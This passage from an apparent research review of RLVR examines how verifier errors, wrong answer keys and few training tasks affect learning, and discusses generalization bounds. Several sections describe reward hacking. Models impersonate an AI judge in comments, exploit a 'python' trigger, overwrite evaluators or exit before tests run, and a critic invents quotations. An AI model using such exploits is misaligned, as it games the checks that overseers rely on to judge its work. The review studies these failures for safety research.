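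But J for each question can't explain why Qwen tolerated Lv and colleagues' reversed rewards, since a fully reversed question has a J of −1. The difference is probably which wrong answers earn the reward. A reversed question rewards every wrong answer equally, and those answers have little in common across questions. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so each rewarded one answer the model already tended to give. The average reward during training was 149% higher with these labels than with correct ones.

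Gupta and Joshi argue that the two sides mostly studied different kinds of noise, and that seems right. The two sides also differ over how large a loss matters. A loss of 1.5 points from 10% wrong labels is similar to the loss Plesner and colleagues found at moderate noise rates and called small. The main disagreement is about what to expect in practice. Zhu and Kang have the better argument here, because an answer key doesn't change at random between training steps, so its errors don't average out.

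### When a model learns an exploit

Rad and colleagues' equation can be adapted to describe how an exploit spreads, because the same calculation works for any two groups of answers with different average rewards. Let $x$ be the share of answers that use the exploit, $e$ their average reward, and $h$ the average reward of all other answers, including failed attempts. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{e - h}{\sigma} \, [x(1-x)]^2$$

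The exploit spreads only if the model sometimes produces it by chance ($x > 0$) and the verifier rewards it more often than honest attempts ($e > h$). This is a simplification because it treats exploits and honest attempts as separate, when in a real model an update to one also changes the other.

Other things being equal, an exploit that starts in 5% of answers spreads about 23 times as fast as one that starts in 1%. Chance therefore plays a large part when an exploit is rare. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against a judge with a known weakness collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into giving empty answers.

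To change what is learned, a verifier error must also reward the same behaviour repeatedly, which random false positives do not do. Gupta and Joshi mention that the model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In Zhang's study, each of the wrong programs could earn a reward repeatedly, but only on its own task, which was one of 250. In a run with a single task, the same flaw would be present at every step.

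An exploit has a larger advantage when honest attempts rarely earn a reward. In the decimal sums, honest attempts initially succeeded about 20% of the time, while "python" always worked. As a model improves, its honest success rate $h$ rises and the exploit loses its advantage, so the outcome can depend on whether honest solutions or the exploit spread first. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in models that could overwrite their evaluator. Early attempts to overwrite it failed and the models went back to solving the problems, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

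*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) simulates training with a verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. The effect on correctness depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They found the same failure in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that ended in the right two, so copying it always earned the reward. The team first trained the model to give correct, copied and rejected answers in a ratio of 3:3:4. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying earned no more than answering correctly,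 so the model probably learned to copy because copying is easier to do reliably than applying the rules.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Stopping an exploit therefore requires information that the verifier doesn't provide. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's test answers were correct. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

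## Do verifier errors do more damage when there are few tasks?

Suppose each task independently has a 10% chance of having a wrong answer key. A run on one task then has a 10% chance of training only on a wrong key. A run on ten tasks will have one wrong key on average, but about 7% of these runs will have three or more. A run on 1,000 tasks will have between 80 and 120 wrong keys about 97% of the time.

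The expected share of wrong keys is 10% in every case, so having few tasks doesn't make errors more common. It makes runs differ more from each other. For $n$ tasks, the standard deviation of the share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}}$$

That is 30 percentage points for one task, 9.5 for ten and about 1 for 1,000. The chance that most of the keys are wrong falls much faster:

| Tasks | Chance of no wrong keys | Chance that more than half are wrong |
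|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.003% | Practically 0 |

Even ten tasks therefore give good protection against a mostly wrong dataset, though not against having some wrong keys.

More rollouts don't help, because a wrong answer key stays the same for the whole run. Newer algorithms don't seem to help either. Zhu and Kang tried five of them on wrongly labelled data, and none did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO. On AIME problems, these runs began to get worse after about 400 steps, while a model trained on correct labels kept improving.

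The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If 380 tasks share ten checkers, the dataset is as exposed to checker bugs as a set of ten tasks. If all the tasks share one judge, adding tasks gives no protection against its flaws.

The damage this does depends on what the model learns from a wrong answer key. No published experiment appears to vary both the number of tasks and the type of verifier error with fewer than 100 tasks. The available studies vary only one of the two or compare much larger datasets.

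### Four answer keys for one problem

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem with four different answer keys:

| Answer key | Did the model learn to match it? | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (the original, slightly wrong) | Yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| A number in the hundreds of thousands or more | No | 64.4 | 9.6 |
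| 4 | Yes | 57.0 | 9.2 |

The untrained model scored 36.0% on MATH500, so it improved with every key. These are each run's best scores on each test, and the final scores may be lower.

The difference in results between the 12.8 and 12.7 keys is well within sampling error. The 12.8 key rejects the model's most common answer, which is more accurate, but this did no measurable harm, probably because both answers come from nearly the same reasoning. To reach 12.8, the model still has to find the constant, set up the equation and take a cube root, and only the last digit is wrong. A rollout with a mistake in the earlier steps will usually miss 12.8 and earn nothing. The reward therefore still depends on most of the solution, and the error it reinforces, rounding one cube root upwards, rarely matters on other problems.

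The model never produced the huge number used as the answer key, so every rollout failed and only the other terms in the training objective had any effect. The score supports this explanation, because a run with those terms and no reward reached 65.4%.

An answer key of 4 did more harm because the untrained model sometimes gave that answer, so GRPO had something to reinforce. But no sound calculation gives 4. A wind of 4 miles per hour would put one pound of pressure on the sail, while the problem specifies 32. By comparison, a wind of 12.8 miles per hour would produce 32.8 pounds. To earn the reward, the model had to make a serious error or give an answer that its own working didn't support, and either habit could carry over to other problems.

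It is less certain that a reachable wrong key is worse than no reward. The gap between 57.0% and 64.4% is about 2.4 standard errors, and each score comes from a single run. Runs with almost no reward also vary a lot, with the wrongly keyed problem and the overly hard problem described earlier giving 54.0% and 45.0%. The 16-point gap between the key 4 and the correct key, however, is much too large to be sampling error in the test.

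Youden's J, the gap between how often good and bad answers earn a reward, doesn't capture the difference between the answer keys 12.8 and 4. If only answers that round to 12.7 count as good, the key of 12.8 rejects all of them and accepts at least 15% of the others, so J is about −0.15 or lower. J is also negative for the key of 4. The equation from Rad and colleagues predicts that wrong answers will replace correct ones in both cases, and this happened on the sail problem itself. But J measures only final answers, and mostly the reasoning carries over to other problems.

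Training with a key of 4 scored 16.4 points lower than training with the correct key. If one single-task run in ten had a key that bad, the average loss would be roughly 1.6 points, close to the 1.5 points that Zhu and Kang measured with 10% wrong labels in a large dataset. The two experiments used different models, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that training on few tasks need not increase the average damage. But the loss would fall entirely on one of the ten single-task runs, while every run on the large dataset loses a little.

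### Wrong keys among many problems

Wang and colleagues also corrupted the labels of their full set of 1,209 problems. They trained the same model with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a learned prediction of the reward instead of comparing rollouts within a group:

| Training set | GRPO, MATH500 (%) | GRPO, six-benchmark average (%) | PPO, MATH500 (%) | PPO, six-benchmark average (%) |
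|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,209 problems, original labels | 73.6 | 35.9 | 72.8 | 35.4 |
| 60% wrong | 71.8 | 34.6 | 71.6 | 34.6 |
| 90% wrong | 67.8 | 31.2 | 68.2 | 32.9 |
| Sail problem alone | 72.8 | 35.0 | 72.4 | 33.8 |

The loss at 60% is surprisingly small. To make a wrong label, the team added or subtracted a random number up to 10 and sometimes changed the sign. The model would rarely have given many of these answers, so the wrong labels probably wasted rollouts more often than they reinforced wrong answers.

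With 90% of the labels wrong, about 120 problems still had their original labels, but the model did worse than with the sail problem alone. The team suggests that so many wrong labels can undo some of the benefit of the right ones. Dilution could also explain the result, since only about 13 of the 128 problems in each batch had an unaltered label, while the sail run filled each batch with copies of one usable problem. The difference is less clear with PPO, where the averages across six benchmarks are less than a point apart.

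Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested directly whether reachable wrong keys do more harm. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the keys, either with text that the model was unlikely to produce or with wrong answers that it had just given. The table shows MATH500 accuracy, which was 52.6% before training:

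| Share of wrong keys | Unreachable keys (%) | Reachable keys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6 | 77.8 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 73.6 |
| 50% | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| 70% | 76.4 | 74.2 |
| 90% | 73.4 | 43.0 |

The results fall in the same order as in the sail experiment. With 90% unreachable keys, the model was in effect training on the 80 problems with correct keys, and it still gained about 21 points. With 90% reachable keys, it ended up worse than before training. The reachable keys were a harsher test than most real errors, because the team kept choosing new wrong answers from the model's current output. A fixed wrong key may become unreachable as the model improves.

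Between 30% and 70%, the type of wrong key made little difference on MATH500. Yang and colleagues observed that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate at a similar rate on wrongly keyed and correctly keyed problems. They attribute this to shared weights, since an update that improves reasoning on one problem also helps on others. Their theory puts the net push towards right answers on the wrongly keyed problems at

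$$\Delta = \gamma (1 - \rho) G_c - \rho G_n$$

where $\rho$ is the share of wrong keys, $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed problems, and $\gamma$ measures how much an update on one problem helps another. The theory also assumes that the model initially prefers the right answer to the wrong one.

This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a wrong key to do more damage when there are few tasks. In a run on one wrongly keyed problem, $\rho = 1$ and $\Delta = -G_n$, because no correctly keyed problems offset the error. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and $G_c = G_n$, training favors right answers on balance as long as fewer than a third of the keys are wrong. With a 10% error rate, more than a third will be wrong in 10% of one-task runs, about 1% of ten-task runs and practically no runs with 1,000 tasks. But the formula describes only answers to the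 training problems. In the sail run, the model came to favor 12.8 over the right answer on the training problem while its test scores rose.

Yang and colleagues varied the number of tasks, but only at a much larger scale. With half the keys wrong and reachable, training on 4,000 problems instead of 800 raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 35.5% to 37.8%, and the average over three tests in other subjects from 49.1% to 55.3%. When the wrong keys were unreachable, the averages rose from 36.1% to 40.5% and from 57.2% to 59.7%. Without matching runs on correct keys, it isn't clear whether the larger set reduced the damage from errors or was just a better training set.

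### Models that memorise the key

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied small datasets and wrong keys separately. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 8 to 2,048 problems with correct keys. They then used 2,048 problems and replaced some of the keys with the model's most common wrong answer.

The models that did well with few problems also tolerated wrong keys better. When trained on eight randomly chosen mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach its maximum training reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH500 in that time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points, then began to get worse. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama models deteriorated once half the keys were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles, which were probably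 rare in its pretraining data.

On mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many answer keys were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. The team used language models to judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. When Llama's answers were correct, its reasoning often didn't support them, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Memorising is also the most likely way for a model to learn that the sail problem's answer is 4.

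Further experiments suggest that both weaknesses came from too little earlier training on mathematics and reasoning. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama base model extra pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then supervised training on worked reasoning. After that, reinforcement fine-tuning improved the model when it used eight problems, and also when it used a dataset with 70% wrong answer keys. Wrong keys may therefore do the most damage to models that already learn little from a few tasks, although the team didn't test wrong keys in the eight-problem runs.

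### A flaw that works on every task

Unlike a wrong answer key, which affects one problem, a flaw in a judge can affect all of them. A larger dataset gave little protection against such a flaw when Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems and rewarded it for agreeing with its own majority answer. By step 846, the model was ending its solutions with 0 regardless of the question. In two published examples, it had worked out the correct answer and then replaced it with 0.

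The most detailed study of a flawed judge is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model provides the reward, to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stayed fixed. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at first, but that model soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

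The team had the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in a comparison run with ordinary RLVR. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For a judge that does better than chance, it equals

$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{J \times K}$$

Here $J$ is Youden's J, and $K$ is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of rejected answers that are right. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Since the judge never changed, a large fall in the coefficient suggests that the model learned to write solutions that mislead the judge.

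With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily and accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then declined. The model learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

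### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge voted. If the solution earned a reward of $r$, the critic earned $1 - r$. The judge's accuracy now held up for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was also somewhat higher:

| Training | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
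| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7 |
| Correct answers (RLVR) | 77.3 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and RLVR. The comparison includes three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with RLVR. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

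The training conditions also differed. Debate needed a learning rate four times lower to stay stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower training, rather than the critic, could therefore explain some of the delay in hacking, but it doesn't explain the higher peak as easily.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long responses. The team had to limit critiques to 50–150 words. Even then, the critic learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless something restricts it.

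They also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This sped up hacking, but letting the model reply to the critic largely compensated, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. However, the critic behaved worse. With the weak judge and no reply from the model, it routinely invented quotations from the solution.

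In another test, the team told the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level with or without a critic, probably because it is easier to convince the judge by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. Two simpler remedies failed. Hacking was faster when the judge compared pairs of solutions than when it judged single ones, and accuracy peaked lower and fell more quickly when the model had to write short numbered steps.

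A final experiment shows why a critic can't fully correct a weak judge's errors. The team trained a critic in two ways, both using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too hard for the critic to change.

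### Training on a fifth of the data

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues repeated the RLVR and judge-only runs on a random 20% of the training problems, keeping the other settings the same. Training rewards rose faster in both, but performance on held-out problems was worse. The gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones became large with RLVR but grew much less with the judge.

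The team concludes that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A comment impersonating the judge can work on any problem, unlike a trick for factorising polynomials. They warn that even a fairly small number of exploitable prompts could therefore have outsized effects.

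That is plausible, but the appendix is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Under RLVR, a model can raise its training reward by memorising answers, which doesn't help on new problems. A judge with no answer key gives less incentive to memorise, so the gap would be smaller even if hacking didn't carry over especially well. The judge's reward also partly reflects real improvement in mathematics. In the main text, the team says it doesn't understand why the gap is larger for RLVR.

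The appendix, titled "Smaller Datasets Reward Hack Faster", also doesn't show that fewer tasks make hacking spread further. After an initial period, the judge's reward on held-out problems rose more slowly with the smaller dataset. Reward on the training problems rose faster, but this could come from repetition, since the model saw each problem about five times as often in the same number of steps. The smaller dataset is a fifth of a proprietary one, and that fraction can't be converted into a number of tasks comparable to the other experiments.

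Still, training on fewer tasks increases exposure to a local flaw, if one is present, much more than to a shared one. If a flaw affects one task in 250, as with most of the bugs that got past MBPP's weak tests, it can affect at most 0.4% of the training groups. The same flaw would affect 10% of the groups in a ten-task run and all of them in a one-task run. A flaw in a shared judge affects every group regardless of the number of tasks. With a shared flaw, the extra risk would come mainly from honest learning, which seems to generalise less well from few tasks.

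Other experiments on reward hacking come close to the relevant scale but don't show whether verifier errors do more damage when there are few tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment for inducing reward hacking in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. The model can pass by hard-coding the expected outputs, which requires a different program for each problem, or by exiting before the tests run, which works on all of them. One pass through the problems takes 24 training steps, but the number of problems stays fixed. *SimHack* (2026) varies which problems a run uses, along with settings such as the learning rate, but it draws the problems from a pool of 992 programming problems in which the model can overwrite the tests.

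### One open-ended task

Training on a single task can also go wrong when the grader makes no mistakes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose ideas for two research problems, using one prompt for each. The problems were to improve the pretraining of a small language model and to improve GRPO training on mathematics. An automated system turned each idea into code and ran the experiment. For pretraining, the reward was 1 divided by the final loss, a measure of prediction error, and an idea that failed to run earned 0.

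The average reward rose on both problems, and on the pretraining problem it went from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best reward in each round went up and down without improving. Versions of two common changes (replacing one normalisation method with another, or averaging the model's weights over time) made up 51 of the 128 ideas per round at the start and 119 by the end. The model's reasoning before each answer also became shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, so the reward probably favoured shorter reasoning and simpler ideas.

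The size of the rewards helps to explain this, because the model gains far more from avoiding failures than from finding something new. The unmodified code reached a loss of 3.255, which would earn 0.307. The best idea in the study, which came from a different model, reached 3.141 and would earn 0.318. An exceptional idea therefore earns 0.011 more than an ordinary one, while a failed idea earns 0.307 less, a gap about 27 times as large. If 80% of the ideas in a group work about as well as the original code and the rest fail, GRPO gives an ordinary idea an advantage of about +0.50, an exceptional one +0.59 and a failure −2.0.

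Fewer failures could account for the entire rise in the average reward. If every idea that ran had only matched the original code, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did.

The experiments measured each idea's performance accurately, so the reward was misspecified even though the verifier made no error. The researchers wanted one excellent idea but trained the model to raise the average performance of its ideas. With a single prompt, nothing stopped it from giving nearly the same answer every time. A varied set of research problems might have slowed this collapse, since one change is unlikely to suit all of them, but the team didn't test this.

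Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding longer responses and penalising similar ones. They saw no clear gains in the first few rounds and stopped those runs early. They had more success with a search that trained no model but gave Claude and GPT-5 models the results of earlier ideas. It cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Those models were also stronger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The single-problem runs by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, described earlier, addressed the same weakness by giving the best few rollouts most of the weight in each update.

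The research task also had an ordinary exploit. During early development, models repeatedly changed the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the network. The team blocked this by having the final evaluation reveal the text one token at a time.

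## What can learning theory promise from a handful of tasks?

A generalization bound is a guarantee about tasks that a model has not seen. Typically, it guarantees with 95% probability that the model's average reward on new tasks is at least its average reward on the training tasks, minus a penalty. The new tasks must come from the same source as the training tasks. If a model passes 90% of its training tasks and the penalty is 0.1, it should pass at least 80% of new ones. If the penalty is 1 or more, the guarantee is empty, or "vacuous", because a pass rate can't be lower than zero.

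*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derived the first useful bounds of this kind for RLVR on models with billions of parameters. The bounds required hundreds of thousands of tasks, and the same theorem gives no guarantee for a handful.

### Where the penalty comes from

Suppose someone picks one change to a model's weights in advance and tests it on $m$ randomly drawn tasks. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured pass rate exceeds the true one by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Training is different because it searches through many possible updates, and some of them will do well on the training tasks by luck. If an update takes $C$ bits to write down, there are $2^C$ candidates, and the chance that any of them looks too good by $t$ is at most $2^C e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting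 this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The theorem from Zhu and colleagues has the same structure. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every possible update $h$ satisfies

$$R(h) \ge \hat{R}(h) - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $R(h)$ is the expected reward on new tasks, and $\hat{R}(h)$ is the average reward on the $m$ training tasks, measured by sampling $n$ answers to each from the finished model. $C(h)$ is the size in bits of the compressed weight update, for someone who already has the original model. The term $2\ln C(h)$ allows for updates of different lengths.

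This is a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior probability that each update gets before training, which is higher for updates with shorter descriptions. The bound holds for all updates at once, so it applies to the chosen update however the training algorithm found it.

For a 100-bit update, 95% confidence and many sampled answers, the penalties are:

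| Training tasks | Penalty | Guaranteed pass rate on new tasks after a perfect score in training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.60 | None |
| 100 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 94% |

Even a 100-bit update could in principle store the answers to ten AIME problems, since each answer has at most three digits, or about ten bits. A model could therefore score perfectly on those ten problems without having learned anything but their answers.

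### Why more rollouts cannot replace more tasks

The training score can be misleading because the training tasks happen to be unusually easy or because the model happens to give unusually good answers to them. Sampling more answers per task removes only the second kind of luck. For the 100-bit update and 16 tasks, the penalty is 2.2 with eight answers, 1.8 with 64 and 1.6 with a million.

If a model always solves half of all tasks and never solves the other half, a million answers to one task will show which half that task belongs to, but not how common each kind is. The rollouts written during training don't appear in the formula and matter only through the update they produce.

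With a single task, the penalty is at least 1.36 even if the update takes no bits to encode, so no bound of this form can guarantee anything at 95% confidence.

### How Zhu and colleagues got useful bounds

In practice, it is hard to make $C(h)$ small enough. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to limit the size of an update, adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's weight matrices. Even at rank 1, the smallest setting, this usually means training millions of numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that rank-1 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B gave vacuous bounds however coarsely they rounded those numbers.

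In their solution, Progressive RLVR, they first trained a teacher with ordinary RLVR and a much larger LoRA update. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher on text the student had written, changing only 3,984 numbers. Finally, they rounded each of these numbers to one of five values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The size of the teacher's update doesn't affect the bound, because only the size of the final update enters into it.

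They did this in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using between 438,908 and 2.5 million training tasks in each area. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

In mathematics, the update took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 problems, so the formula gives a penalty of about 7.7 percentage points for the limited number of tasks and 1 point for the limited number of answers. Measuring training accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems adds another 2.2 points. With only 16 tasks, the task penalty for the same update would be about 13, or 1,300 percentage points. Even bringing it below 1 would take about 2,700 tasks.

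Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the model new capabilities that generalize. The bounds support the claim about generalization, but not necessarily the one about new capabilities. The 51-point improvement was on database queries, where the original model scored about 5% and answers had to appear inside special tags, so some of the gain probably came from learning the format.

The team lists two limitations: the bounds assume that new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, and the experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model. Contamination may be a third. The theorem adds no penalty for the original model, which is valid only if that model doesn't depend on the training tasks. If its pretraining data included some of these public problems, the guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

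### How small an update can be

The student's update uses TinyLoRA, which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. TinyLoRA combines the main directions already in each weight matrix using fixed random matrices, and trains only the coefficients of the combination. Different parts of the network can share coefficients, so the whole update can be as small as one number.

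Reinforcement fine-tuning of only 13 parameters, or 208 bits, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached only 83%. The formula gives a penalty of about 0.10 for a 208-bit update trained on GSM8K's 7,500 problems.

Part of that 15-point gain may come from a low starting score. Another experiment in the same paper used harder training problems. Its model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, which reached 55.2%.

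Morris and colleagues offer two explanations for why such small updates work. One is that a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout, whereas supervised training trains the model to learn every detail of the example solutions. But this limit is very loose, since the 1.4 million rollouts in a single-problem run could carry up to 1.4 million bits. The other explanation is that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

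The second explanation fits better with the differences between models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested more model families. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score by 6.9 points with four trained parameters, 16.9 points with 256, and 28.5 points with an 81-million-parameter LoRA update. But training four or fewer parameters raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. The gains from tiny updates therefore seem to depend on what Qwen learned in pretraining, and not on RLVR alone.

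Larger RLVR updates also have a simple structure. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted each model's original weights from its trained weights. They kept only the strongest rank-1 component of each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the original model. The resulting models had on average 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The same procedure didn't work for models trained with supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

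The paper describes this as recovering 99% of the gain, but the 99% is a ratio of accuracies. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 79.2% and have 97% of the gain. The result is still striking, but a rank-1 update is large for the purposes of the bound. If its three million numbers were stored at one bit each, it would take more than a million tasks to bring the penalty below 1.

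The reason for this structure is uncertain. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the rank-1 component's share of the update grows early in training and is larger with LoRA. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) cites the possible explanation that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours solutions that stay close to the original model.

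Morris et al. and Kulkarni et al. trained on thousands of problems. Their results show that a good update can be very small, but they don't show that a few tasks are enough to find it.

### Why one task can still be enough

A model can generalise well even when the bound guarantees nothing, because the bound has to cover the worst case, including a model that memorises the answer to its one training problem. Whether a real model does that depends largely on its pretraining.

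In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on single mathematics problems, and all three learned to solve their training problem every time. Llama's accuracy on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to about 40%, though such a low starting score suggests that much of the gain came from better formatting. Qwen gained up to 50 points, and OLMo didn't improve. A guarantee based only on the number of tasks and the training score would have to hold for OLMo too, so it couldn't promise the gains that Llama and Qwen made. The choice of task also matters. Wu and colleagues found that training on one logic puzzle helped only with puzzles of the same type.

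In principle, a bound can take account of pretraining through its prior. The penalty for an update $h$ depends on $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P(h)$ is the update's prior probability, and a short description is just one reason to assign a high probability. Suppose there were good grounds, before seeing the training tasks, to give a 10% probability to the exact update that training later finds. The penalty for 16 tasks would then fall from 1.60 to 0.43, and a perfect training score would guarantee at least 57% on new tasks.

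*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this approach to prompt optimization and gets useful bounds from little data by using more informative priors. Nobody appears to have done the same for RLVR on a few tasks, and it would be hard because the prior has to single out the right update in advance. The tasks would also have to be a random sample, but Wang and colleagues picked the sail problem by ranking a whole pool.

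### Other theories of small training sets

Zhang and colleagues, who compared training sets of 8 to 1,209 problems, also proved a theorem that they describe as a lower bound on the data RLVR needs. In fact, it gives a number of update steps that is *sufficient*. If $\epsilon$ is the gap between the model's initial expected reward and the best achievable one, and $\epsilon'$ is the target gap, then

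$$N \ge O\left(\ln \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon'}\right)$$

steps are enough, with one sample per step.

The proof assumes that the expected reward changes smoothly with the weights, and that its gradient is large whenever the reward is well below the best achievable level. The second assumption, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, is plausible for a model that already solves many of the tasks, but it fails for a task the model never solves, because the gradient is then almost zero.

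A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes each step's gradient is, on average, the gradient for the whole distribution of tasks. This is true if every step uses a new random task, but if a run keeps reusing the same 16 tasks, the gradient points towards higher rewards on those 16. The theorem therefore assumes the generalization that a theory of small training sets would need to explain.

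The logarithm also understates how quickly the number of steps grows as the target gap $\epsilon'$ shrinks. To control gradient noise, the proof requires a step size proportional to $\epsilon'$, so halving the gap at least doubles the number of steps when noise is the limiting factor.

Zhang and colleagues say their experiments validate the theory, because performance dropped with fewer than 16 problems. But the number of distinct tasks doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem can't predict such a threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. In their results table, training on eight problems gave the same MATH score as training on 16 (69.8%). The average over six benchmarks was lower with eight (44.0% against 48.4%), but about two thirds of that difference came from two small competition sets.

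Hu and colleagues instead compare training on one problem to a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible answer is a machine, and a correct answer is one that pays out. Bandit theory shows that a gambler who tries one machine at a time can learn which is best. This matches their finding that a model can master a problem with one rollout per step. With four rollouts per step, Llama learned in about half as many steps, but its test accuracy didn't rise.

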